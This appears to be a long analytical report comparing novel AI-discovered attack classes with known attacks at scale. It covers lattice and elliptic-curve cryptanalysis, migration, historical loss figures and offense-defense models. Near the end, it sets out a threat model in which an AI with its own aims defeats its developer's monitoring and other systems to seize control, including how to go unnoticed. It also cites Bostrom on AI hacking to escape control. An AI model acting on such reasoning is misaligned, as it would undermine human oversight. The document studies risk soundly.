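| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |

Cryptographers want the running time of the best attack to grow exponentially with the problem size, because then a modest increase in size makes the attack infeasible. Quasi-polynomial growth is much slower, though still faster than polynomial growth.

However, the result is asymptotic. It describes what happens as the problem becomes very large and doesn't guarantee that the attack is faster at any particular size. Suppose a real attack had an exponent 20 times as large as the one in the quasi-polynomial column. At size 256 it would take 2^1,280 operations, compared with 2^256 for the exponential attack. It would still be slower at size 1,024. It would be faster by size 4,096, but that wouldn't help an attacker if nobody uses sizes that large.

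ML-KEM and ML-DSA are in a similar position. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that both standards build their lattices from blocks of size 256. Stronger versions use more blocks of the same size, but the new attack gains its advantage as blocks get larger and needs much more computation as blocks are added. Even against the weakest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. The best previous attacks need vastly fewer but are still far from practical.

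The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) has 21 members, all cryptographers from companies and universities, who set it up only days before the announcement. Several of them had received the results on 16 November. The group concluded that organisations should keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. But it expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will make it practical. It therefore recommends using the strongest version of each standard that an application can support, and developing more alternatives based on different mathematics.

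CIRG mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices. These need no quantum computer, and their running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain search problems are.

Otto reports that three other papers in the release raised confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic also told the review group that it had found no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack by an ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG calls the findings on unstructured lattices meaningful evidence of security. But the value of a failed search as evidence depends on the effort behind it, and the group urges AI companies to share what they tried and how hard they tried.

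Of the published results, this attack comes closest to a new kind, although it doesn't break anything at real key sizes. It changes how the required work grows instead of only speeding up an existing method. But it is less new than Spectre, which broke an assumption that defenders had never noticed. Cryptographers already suspected that structure might help attackers, and they developed unstructured alternatives partly for that reason.

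### What the companies have disclosed

The lattice papers came out after a weekend of rumours that AI could break widely used encryption. Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but that these were not an "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery, according to The Register (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

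Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the companies' announcement on 5 December as part of an effort to calm the alarm this caused. It established several facts:

- Researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately, in recent months.
- The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.
- They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.
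- They are not an immediate threat to the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret and have restricted access to the findings. Neither the companies nor the US agencies have named an affected algorithm.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how much security the affected schemes have lost or how much computation an attack would require. A loss of 20 bits could be harmless, while a loss of 70 could be disastrous. Even if someone leaked that a scheme was "broken", outsiders still wouldn't know how serious the loss was. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a very widely used scheme, was broken. But Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a scheme broken when an attack is impractical but requires less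 computation than the scheme's designers promised, as happened with HAWK-512.

It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weakness, or whether anyone had found it before. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew, and notes that only people with access to classified information could say. The companies' separate discoveries suggest that others could find such weaknesses too, much as several teams independently found Meltdown. This is a reason to worry about relying on secrecy in the long term, although it can still give defenders time.

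The absence of known attacks isn't very reassuring either. Somebody who intercepts encrypted messages can break them on their own computers without leaving any trace on the victim's. Birch points out that a successful codebreaker also has good reason to hide their success. In 1917 Britain disguised how it had obtained a secret German telegram so that Germany wouldn't change its codes.

### Guessing which algorithms are weak

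The affected algorithms are almost certainly public-key schemes, as Green and Aumasson would have predicted. The recommended remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which replaces public-key schemes such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography but would not repair a weakness in AES. Aumasson had also been confident that language models would not break any established scheme, and that prediction now looks doubtful.

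In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the agency's advice that the most common elliptic curves, which use 256-bit numbers, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including those curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. It also accepted a temporary method that combines an old curve with ML-KEM, although it had previously opposed such combinations. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, takes this as a sign of how urgently the agency wants people to move.

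He also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers. A better quantum algorithm alone would not be a significant threat, because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run it, and the agency mentioned no breakthrough in building one.

Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA with large keys. He would expect the same choices in the new advice even without a new attack. His objection is strong because the agency presented its list as examples of algorithms that its existing rules don't approve, so the list alone is weak evidence of what the AI companies found.

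Other public comments add little. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian cites, thinks people are reading too much into the advice. Valsorda's reading and Schneier's source both support 256-bit elliptic curves as the most likely candidate, but this is still an informed guess.

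Whether the weaknesses amount to a new attack class depends on undisclosed details. They belong on the top rung of the ladder if they make an attack practical, but are closer to the HAWK result if they only reduce the margin of safety. Even a practical attack could use familiar methods, because an old technique can break an assumption. AI would then have caused the harm people fear from new kinds of attack without the superhuman originality they usually imagine it would need.

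The public may not learn the answer soon. Soghoian relays a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had halted the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency also proposed rules for further work, including security clearances and a first look at the findings. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

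### Why everything fails together

A weakness in an encryption algorithm endangers every product that uses it, whoever wrote the software, while a mistake in one encryption library endangers only the products that use that library. If 256-bit elliptic curves turned out to be weak, browsers, messaging apps and software updates could all be at risk at once. This would be a larger common-mode failure than PHP2Shell, in which differences between servers protected many websites. Differences in software would not help when every version correctly performs the same weak calculation. A firewall would not help either, because a message crossing the internet may have only its encryption to protect it.

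A weakness can affect many keys at once, but an attacker usually has to break each key separately. If that cost $1 million a key, nobody would use the attack to read ordinary people's email. But a spy agency might pay that much for the key that signs a popular program's updates, because it could then send malicious software to all the program's users. Valsorda suggests that the US agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" could fit an attack like this, which is possible now but too expensive for most organisations. The danger would spread if the attack became cheaper.

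### Migration as a form of repair

If a cryptographic algorithm has a mathematical weakness, longer keys sometimes restore enough security. Otherwise, the only remedy is to replace the algorithm everywhere. This process, called migration, takes much longer than installing a patch because both ends of a connection have to support the new method.

Secure connections are the easiest part to move, and Valsorda recommends moving them first, using the widely available combination of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM. An attacker would have to break both to read the traffic.

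Signatures take longer to repair. When a browser checks that a website is genuine, it relies on a chain of signed certificates that leads back to one of a small number of trusted "root" keys. Hurst explains that adding a new, stronger root is not enough, because an attacker who can forge certificates under the old root can fool any device that still trusts it, even if the device also trusts the new one. The repair is complete only when the old root is gone from every device.

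This can be especially hard when a device's method of checking updates is built into the hardware, because the owner would have to replace the circuit board to change it. Hurst gives a discouraging example from an earlier change to the internet's address system. The US government told its agencies to start signing their web addresses by December 2009, and nearly seventeen years later some federal addresses still lacked signatures.

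US and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as their goal for upgrading, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own upgrades several years from now, but have moved the date forward to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The change suggests that the people who know most about the weaknesses take them seriously. But it doesn't prove that a practical attack exists, since the companies may be acting because they expect their models to find better attacks.

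Unlike most software repairs, migration to a new algorithm can start before attackers know how to exploit the weakness. If it finishes before they find out, the repair time is zero. Publishing an ordinary patch often reveals the flaw, but telling people to change algorithms need not reveal the attack.

Migrating too quickly also has risks. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the agency's advice because the replacement algorithms are relatively new. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition, turned out to be breakable on a laptop in an hour. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration could take important systems offline. Combining old and new algorithms reduces the risk from weak new algorithms but does little to prevent outages. CIRG also recommends designing systems so that algorithms can be replaced quickly, which would make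 the next migration easier as well.

### Recorded traffic

Migrating to a new algorithm can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt once they are able to. A software patch at least stops further break-ins through the same flaw, but an attacker who breaks the old algorithm can still read the intercepted messages after the migration.

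Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years, and a hospital finishes migrating at the start of 2031. An attack that first became practical in 2045 would still expose records the hospital sent in 2030, if somebody had kept a copy. The hospital would have met the official deadline and might have had no other security flaws.

The amount of recorded traffic at risk depends on the cost of the attack. Modern connections normally use a fresh key each time, so an attacker may have to repeat the attack for every conversation. If each attack were expensive, the damage would be limited to valuable targets such as diplomats and military commanders. If the cost later fell, an attacker could decrypt recorded conversations that had not seemed worth the expense before.

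A forged signature, unlike decrypted traffic, is mainly useful while somebody still trusts the old key. Valsorda and Hurst therefore both prioritize protecting information that must stay secret for years. Each month of delay adds to the traffic that nobody can protect later.

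## Which worry carries more catastrophic risk

Familiar kinds of attack have caused almost all the recorded damage, but a new kind could do more harm in a single event than anything on record. Which carries more catastrophic risk depends mostly on whether ordinary flaws can make many systems fail at once and on what the attacker needs to achieve.

| Case | Rung of novelty | Systems exposed | Access needed | Repair time | Harm so far |
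|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 worms | 1 for the flaw, at most 3 for NotPetya | Unpatched Windows machines; WannaCry hit over 200,000 | A network connection | Patch came 59 days before WannaCry, but many owners had not installed it | Billions of dollars; disrupted hospitals |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 4 | Processors in billions of devices | Code running on the machine | Meltdown: fixes ready at publication; Spectre: years | Little on public record |
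| Firefox's 271 flaws | 1 | Copies of Firefox older than version 150 | Usually a visit to a malicious page, plus a sandbox escape | One release | None known |
| PHP2Shell | 1 for the flaws, at most 3 for the exploit | Over 22.6 million potentially affected instances | A web request, with no password | Patch came a day after the leak, but millions of servers still lack it | 25 machines in the largest known campaign; precautionary shutdowns |
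| Zero Energy | 3 | One simulated network | A machine inside the network | Not applicable | None (a test) |
| Undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses | 5 if an attack is practical | Unknown, possibly much of the internet | Probably intercepted traffic or a public key | Years; the official goal is the start of 2031 | None known |

None of the six was clearly a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths, weeks without an essential service, or a setback to a national economy. Comparing Spectre and Meltdown with the worms shows that the number of exposed systems is a poor guide to harm.

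The cases differ most in how long repairs take. Owners of machines with ordinary flaws usually had a patch but were slow to install it. On the two highest rungs, a full repair can mean replacing chips or algorithms, which no company can do alone. Meltdown was an exception, partly because of luck.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how two dangers can look equal on average and still be very different.

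Suppose software contains 1,000 separate flaws of known classes. Each affects a different 20,000 systems, and attackers have a 5% chance of taking over all of them. On average, attackers succeed with 50 flaws and compromise a million systems. If the outcome for each flaw is independent of the others, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is about 138,000 systems. The chance that attackers compromise two million or more is less than one in a billion.

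Now suppose that instead of those flaws there is one new attack class, with a 1% chance of working, that could compromise 100 million systems. The average is again a million compromised systems, but the actual number is either zero or 100 million.

Average losses are the same in these two worlds. Someone who wants to avoid a catastrophe should still much prefer the first, because a society can budget for a million compromised machines a year but might not cope with 100 million at once.

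This seems to favour the novelty worry only because the example assumed that the ordinary flaws were independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a shared cause makes half of the attacks on them succeed at once, compromising 10 million systems. The average barely changes, but the worst outcomes become much more likely.

| Invented world | Average compromised | Standard deviation | Chance of 5 million or more |
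|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent flaws | 1 million | 138,000 | Practically zero |
| One new class | 1 million | About 10 million | 1% |
| 1,000 flaws that may fail together | 1.09 million | About 906,000 | 1% |

If a catastrophe means at least five million affected systems, the second and third worlds are equally likely to produce one. The new class could still affect more systems at worst, since the ordinary flaws affect only 20 million in total.

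The least certain number in the example is the 1% chance that the new class works, which nobody has a good way to estimate. If the true chance were one in 10,000, the average would fall from a million systems to 10,000. The chance that attackers exploit an ordinary flaw is easier to estimate because there are records of past exploitation.

### Why ordinary flaws might fail together

Attacks on real flaws can succeed together for several reasons. Many products may share a component, as with PHP. A new AI model may let many attackers write working exploits in the same month, so flaws that had been safe because they were hard to exploit all become dangerous at once. The people who write patches may also get more reports than they can handle, which would keep every flaw open longer.

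The attacker can also be the shared cause of many simultaneous failures. A government that has collected 500 flaws over several years can exploit them all on the same day, even though the flaws have nothing technical in common.

Insurers worry about shared causes because losses are hard to spread across customers when many of them file claims at once. Bloomberg's *Global Cyber Attack Could Cost $121.4 Billion, Lloyd's Estimates* describes a scenario in which an attack makes a widely used cloud provider fail. The insurance market Lloyd's of London put the average loss at $53 billion and the extreme at $121.4 billion. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* describes another scenario, in which a fictional ransomware strain called Bashe hits 600,000 businesses within 24 hours and costs almost $200 billion. Neither scenario depends on a new class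 of attack, but both are hypothetical, and their totals depend heavily on assumptions about how far the failure spreads.

### Repair time and lasting harm

The invented example includes the number of compromised machines but not how long machines stay open to attack. Suppose attackers can break into 100,000 systems a day. They could reach a million systems if everyone installs a patch within 10 days, or all 100 million if repair takes 1,000 days. A new class is more dangerous in this respect because its repair is likely to be slow, but an ordinary flaw in equipment that nobody updates can stay open just as long.

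To cause a catastrophe, an attacker who has compromised a machine must also gain control of something people depend on and do damage that outlasts the effort to restore it. Johansmeyer argues that losses from cyberattacks are naturally limited because the damage is reversible. After Hurricane Ida, crews had to make repairs at tens of thousands of sites, some of them hard to reach, whereas technicians can often restore a computer from a backup remotely.

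The ability to restore systems after an attack is a good reason to expect most attacks to fall short of catastrophe. That reason is weaker when an attack destroys equipment or people die before service returns. Restoring from a backup also can't undo the theft of secrets, so a break in encryption may do harm without damaging any machines.

Reversibility also depends on how many systems fail at once. Suppose one compromised machine in 100,000 controls equipment that is slow to replace. An attack on a million machines would then disable 10 pieces of such equipment, which a country could probably repair with its existing crews and spare parts. An attack on a hundred million would disable 1,000, and the crews and parts might run out. Harm can therefore grow faster than the number of compromised machines, so the average number compromised understates the risk from rare, very large attacks.

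The largest published estimates involve failures of this kind. Johansmeyer cites a 2015 Lloyd's scenario in which a cyberattack blacks out the northeastern United States and costs $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In a 2023 scenario, an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. He finds it hard to give either estimate much credence because they extrapolate so far from limited data.

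### The case for novelty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would defeat humanity in a conflict. They make this argument in "We'd Lose", chapter 6 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, says that trying to counter, contain or keep up with such an AI would be "a dicey affair".

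A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. A beginner who could predict those moves would play nearly as well as the grandmaster. Similarly, the fact that nobody can describe a superintelligence's best attack is no evidence that it lacks one. The real world may be even less favourable to defenders than chess is to the beginner, because both chess players know all the rules, whereas the Spectre attack exploited a property of processors that their designers had overlooked.

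In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists hacking among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter. An AI could hack to steal money and hardware and to escape human control. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which includes defenders with their own AI systems.

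Bostrom also gives an example of unforeseen methods. According to the encyclopaedia article *Nick Bostrom*, he points out that even existing programs have found hardware solutions that looked unworkable but worked, which makes it doubtful that anyone could reliably isolate a superintelligence. In the best-known case, a simple search program, with no intelligence and no assumptions about what a circuit board was for, had to build an oscillator without a component that seemed essential. It turned its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

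These arguments show that a disastrous new class of attack is possible and that past experience can't rule it out, but they don't show how likely it is. The claim that nobody could foresee such an attack would be true whether or not one exists, so it gives no reason to put the probability at 1% rather than 0.01%.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom rely less on new kinds of attack than readers may assume. Their main claim is that the AI would win, and it could win by exploiting ordinary flaws. Bostrom's hacking superpower could consist entirely of finding memory-safety errors faster than everyone else combined. If so, the scale worry would account for the hacking part of their argument, and novelty would matter only against targets with no usable ordinary flaws.

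### The case for scale

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues for catastrophic risk from much weaker assumptions. Its hypothetical attacker wants money, has good technical skills and is limited mainly by a lack of human labour. The paper explicitly does not assume a state's capabilities, inside access or "novel cryptographic breaks".

Building an exploit costs about the same whether 100 people or 100 million use the software, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. Small and badly maintained systems have stayed safe because they weren't worth the effort. AI agents make exploits cheaper to build, so attackers can profit even if most attempts fail. For example, if an attempt costs $10 and one in 1,000 works, the attacker breaks even when each success brings in $10,000.

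Once inside, agents can tailor the attack by reading the victim's documents and working out what is most valuable. The paper also predicts that attackers will get in through neglected devices and move from there into more sensitive systems, so failures will spread faster than people can respond.

The economic step is convincing and fits what Anthropic has seen of smaller targets becoming worth attacking. The last step is much weaker. The attacker in the paper wants to maximise total profit, not damage, and has little to gain from a collapse of the banks that process the payments. Thefts spread across thousands of unrelated victims would look like the first world in the invented example, with large and fairly predictable losses. They would be catastrophic only if they also cascaded or shared a cause. The paper predicts that they will, but does not estimate how often.

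*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations whose defences lag behind, finds that more vulnerabilities are already available than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, attackers' time limits the number of attacks, and AI could increase that number without finding any new flaws. These organisations benefit only partly from the security spending of companies like Apple and Google, because they often run software and systems of their own that nobody else will fix.

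The scale worry also includes attackers with motives other than profit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI hackers would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Some people do want to cause as much damage as possible, but far fewer than want money.

### Does defence catch up?

More hacking by AI won't necessarily help attackers forever, because defenders can use the same tools. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of what happens as both sides invest more in finding flaws.

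Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is therefore the attacker's finds multiplied by the share that the defender missed:

A × (N − D) / N

With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has |
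|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more effort mostly gives the attacker more ways in. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that few are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling". They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with few troops leaves gaps and one with enough troops can cover the whole front. Guo and colleagues also expect attackers to gain first, but think a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

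Under the model, today's evidence may not settle the long-run question. Security researchers have argued that defenders gain little by finding flaws, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. Their argument holds in the first row of the table but not in the last. AI tools may also help defenders sooner than the model predicts, because two similar tools are more likely than two people to find the same flaws.

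Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. The first is that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that in the long run, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. The second is that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, which leaves out repair time. If defenders found all 1,000 flaws but 5% of machines never received the patches, attackers could still use all of them on those machines. The swing towards defence is therefore much more plausible for Firefox, which updates itself, than for an old router.

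The model also barely covers new classes of flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish technology that creates a new form of conflict from technology that increases the effort put into an existing one, and their argument covers only the second. Suppose someone discovers a new class that adds 500 flaws to the original 1,000. Defenders who had found everything they knew how to look for would have found none of the 500. They could start catching up once they understood the class, but an attacker might need only a few days.

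Defence does not always catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that when missiles are fired at a ship, growth on both sides will keep favouring the attacker, because some missiles always get through and the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. A target that can't be completely defended may be in the same position however much its owner spends.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is worth asking which side has the advantage. It argues that "offense-defense balance" can refer to the cost of attacking, the amount of damage or the temptation to strike first, and that helping defenders is sensible in any case. That is reasonable policy advice, but timing still matters when comparing the two worries, because the danger from known attacks at scale could be temporary, while a new kind of attack could appear at any time.

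### What past losses show

The historical record is the best evidence against expecting a catastrophe of either kind. Johansmeyer's estimates for 24 costly cyber events between 1998 and 2024 add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. Cyber losses in the worst year, 2003, were just over $130 billion. Johansmeyer concludes that societies can absorb such losses and should put more effort into recovering quickly.

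The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* cites insurance scholars who treat a loss of 0.2% to 2% of GDP as significant. Only two events since 1998, the email worms SoBig and MyDoom, did that much damage, each costing just over 0.3% of US GDP. But a loss that is small for the world can be large for the targeted country. NotPetya may have cost Ukraine up to 0.5% of its GDP, about $560 million.

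Johansmeyer also finds that losses have fallen. About 82% of the total came from 1998 to 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the study's average of $14.8 billion. This trend is less reliable than the overall scale of losses, because many of the early figures come from Mi2g, a firm critics accused of exaggerating, or from popular lists of the worst viruses. If those figures are too high, actual losses were even lower than the study's total, but much of the apparent decline may not be real. More recent figures are uncertain too. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling cites an estimate of $8 billion for WannaCry, twice the usual one.

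In one sense, the record supports the worry about scale more than the worry about novelty. Most of the events on the list involved worms or ransomware, and none is known to have needed a new class of attack. In one of the most recent, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, a faulty update to a security product crashed computers around the world. The outage was not an attack, but it is a good example of a common-mode failure.

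Going 27 years without a cyber catastrophe doesn't rule out a rare one. If the chance were 1% a year, there would still be a 76% chance of seeing none in that time. The record also comes almost entirely from a period when a shortage of skilled labour limited attackers, a limit that AI is changing. It is therefore better evidence of how well societies recover from attacks than of how often they will need to recover.

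### What the quantitative models can represent

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is the most detailed attempt to quantify these risks. It models nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to leading states spying on other governments. Other scenarios involve ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

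In each scenario, expected yearly harm is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. If AI raised each factor by half, expected harm would therefore be about five times as high.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Since the full exercise required thousands of estimates, five experts simulated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered for all nine scenarios. A computer then drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

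Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and it rose most in phishing. No single factor explained the increases, so AI seemed to improve both the number and the quality of attacks. The estimates were considerably higher for a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Those higher estimates are probably the better guide to the present because AI has improved so much since October 2025.

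Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The method also caused part of the fall, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the high end. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, human experts predicted much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of 10. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

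The researchers acknowledge that their models can't represent a new class of attack. They describe a completely novel threat as an "unknown unknown" that would need a different approach. One reason for this limit is that they chose scenarios partly for how often they had happened before. Another is that the method estimates how much AI multiplies an existing risk. If nobody has ever carried out an attack, its starting risk is zero, so the method's estimate will be zero too.

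The models describe the stages of an attack in very general terms, so a new class of attack could enter them indirectly, as a higher chance of getting into a network. But the results would still not reflect its most dangerous feature, that it could work against everyone at once, because the models measure harm as a yearly average. The first two worlds in the invented example are identical by that measure.

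The same limitation affects the worry about scale. The researchers say that damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", with rare disasters accounting for a large share of the expected harm, and that experts find such events hard to estimate by intuition. They suggest modelling those events separately and reporting the chance that losses exceed a given amount. Until someone does that, the models are useful for comparing common crimes but provide little information about catastrophes of either kind. The models also leave out defenders' responses, which could make the estimates too high.

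### How the answer changes with the attacker

Criminals have little use for a new kind of attack. Discovering one would be slow and uncertain, and using it widely would expose it. The danger they pose comes almost entirely from known attacks at scale. Since they want to be paid, a catastrophe would most likely be an accident, such as ransomware that spreads much further than its makers intended. The best protection against such accidents is to reduce the number of essential services that depend on the same component.

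States can do more of both kinds of attack. Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, puts the cost of their major attacks at $40 billion over 26 years, a small part of the total for all events. This probably reflects restraint more than inability. A state that discovers a new class of attack has good reason to save it for espionage, and its own systems may share the weakness. Repairing them first may alert its rivals.

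In a major war, much of that restraint could disappear. A state might use everything it had saved on the same day, when damage would be hardest to repair. A new class of attack would be most valuable against a rival's military networks, which may have few ordinary flaws left. A large collection of known kinds of flaw would probably be enough against power, water and hospitals. Known kinds of attack at scale therefore still seem the larger danger to civilians, though a new class would increase the harm in the worst case.

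Novelty matters most when the attacker is **an AI with its own aims**. A criminal can skip a well-defended company and attack another, but an AI trying to take control might have to defeat every system that could stop it, including its own developer's monitoring, other companies' AI systems and military networks.

Suppose there are 20 such systems, and ordinary methods have an independent 50% chance against each. An attacker who needs to get into any one of them is almost certain to succeed, but one who needs all 20 has about a one-in-a-million chance. A new class of attack with a 1% chance of working against all 20 at once would make that second attacker about 10,000 times more likely to succeed. The AI would also need to go unnoticed until it had finished, and defenders are less likely to notice an attack that no monitoring tool is designed to detect.

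That advantage shrinks as ordinary hacking improves. If the chance of defeating each system rose to 99%, an AI using only known kinds of flaw would defeat all 20 about 82% of the time. The Zero Energy results suggest that models are moving in this direction, although nobody was watching that network. An AI might also persuade or pay people to let it in, or owners might choose to give it control of important systems. It would need a new kind of flaw only if none of these routes gave it control of the best-defended systems.

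## How arguments go wrong when the two worries are merged

Many arguments about AI and hacking start from evidence about one worry and end with a conclusion about the other. An alarmed writer may treat a long list of ordinary flaws as proof that no defence can work, while a sceptic may conclude that the danger is small because no new classes of attack have appeared. Each of the six arguments below has a premise that is at least partly true, but skips a step needed to reach its conclusion. The quotations can be used to support these arguments, but most of the people quoted are more careful themselves.

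### AI found thousands of zero-days, so no system is safe

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the columnist Thomas Friedman warned that wide release would give every criminal, terrorist group and country "the ability to hack any major infrastructure system". Newport, who quotes the column in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, thought the alarm was excessive. Illumio, which sells tools for containing break-ins, goes further than Friedman in *Time to rewrite the entire cybersecurity model or face the consequences*, claiming that "anything and everything can be exploited — and eventually will be".

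The premise is sound, since Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. But a flaw in a product doesn't give an attacker a way into every system that runs it. The flaw has to still be there when the attack happens, the attacker has to be able to reach and exploit it, and the other layers of defence have to fail. Finding flaws is also the first step in fixing them, so the same discoveries could make a system safer.

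The file-transfer program curl is a useful test because it has more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Stenberg, describes a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three of the others false alarms and the fourth an ordinary bug. The scan found no memory-safety flaws, and the report credited curl's built-in limits on the size of numbers and blocks of data, which rule out whole groups of mistakes.

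Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. The evidence comes from only one scan of one unusually well-maintained program, and Stenberg expected more bugs to be found. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can be made safer.

A better version of the argument is about time. Joyce (2026), in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, calls every code repository "a liability with a clock on it". Curl has people to fix what a scan finds, but many products don't. Luta Security points out that the system for checking reports, telling software makers and verifying fixes was designed for far fewer of them. Systems whose owners can't keep up may well become unsafe, even if curl does not.

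The intelligence agencies' June 2026 warning was of this more careful kind. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agencies said they expected AI models to transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) turned this into a warning that models might "breach and overwhelm" the defences of governments and businesses worldwide, which the agencies had not predicted. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, stays closer to the original by describing the risk as one of speed and scale.

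### A model attacked a cipher, so ordinary networks will soon fall

*AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, combines Anthropic's results on AES and HAWK with attacks by AI agents on the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs. It concludes that these incidents highlight AI's growing ability to compromise critical digital infrastructure. An AI system wrote the summary, which the OECD says does not represent its official views.

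The entry correctly says that the model attacked weakened versions, but it wrongly calls HAWK a widely used encryption standard, when HAWK was only a proposal for a signature standard. Green explains that the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that is becoming a standard, because Falcon relies on a different hard problem. The AES attack improved modestly on work from 2013 and would still need 2^89 cipher operations, so nobody can run it to check the claimed speedup.

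Arguments that merge the two worries skip a step between ciphers and networks. Progress in cryptanalysis can't explain or predict most break-ins, because someone who gets into a company through a software flaw or a stolen password doesn't need to break its encryption. An agent that is good at break-ins may also be no use against a cipher. Reporting can blur this distinction even when the details are right. Live Science's *AI found a weakness* asks in its headline whether "your data" is under threat, but says in the article that passwords and bank accounts face no immediate risk.

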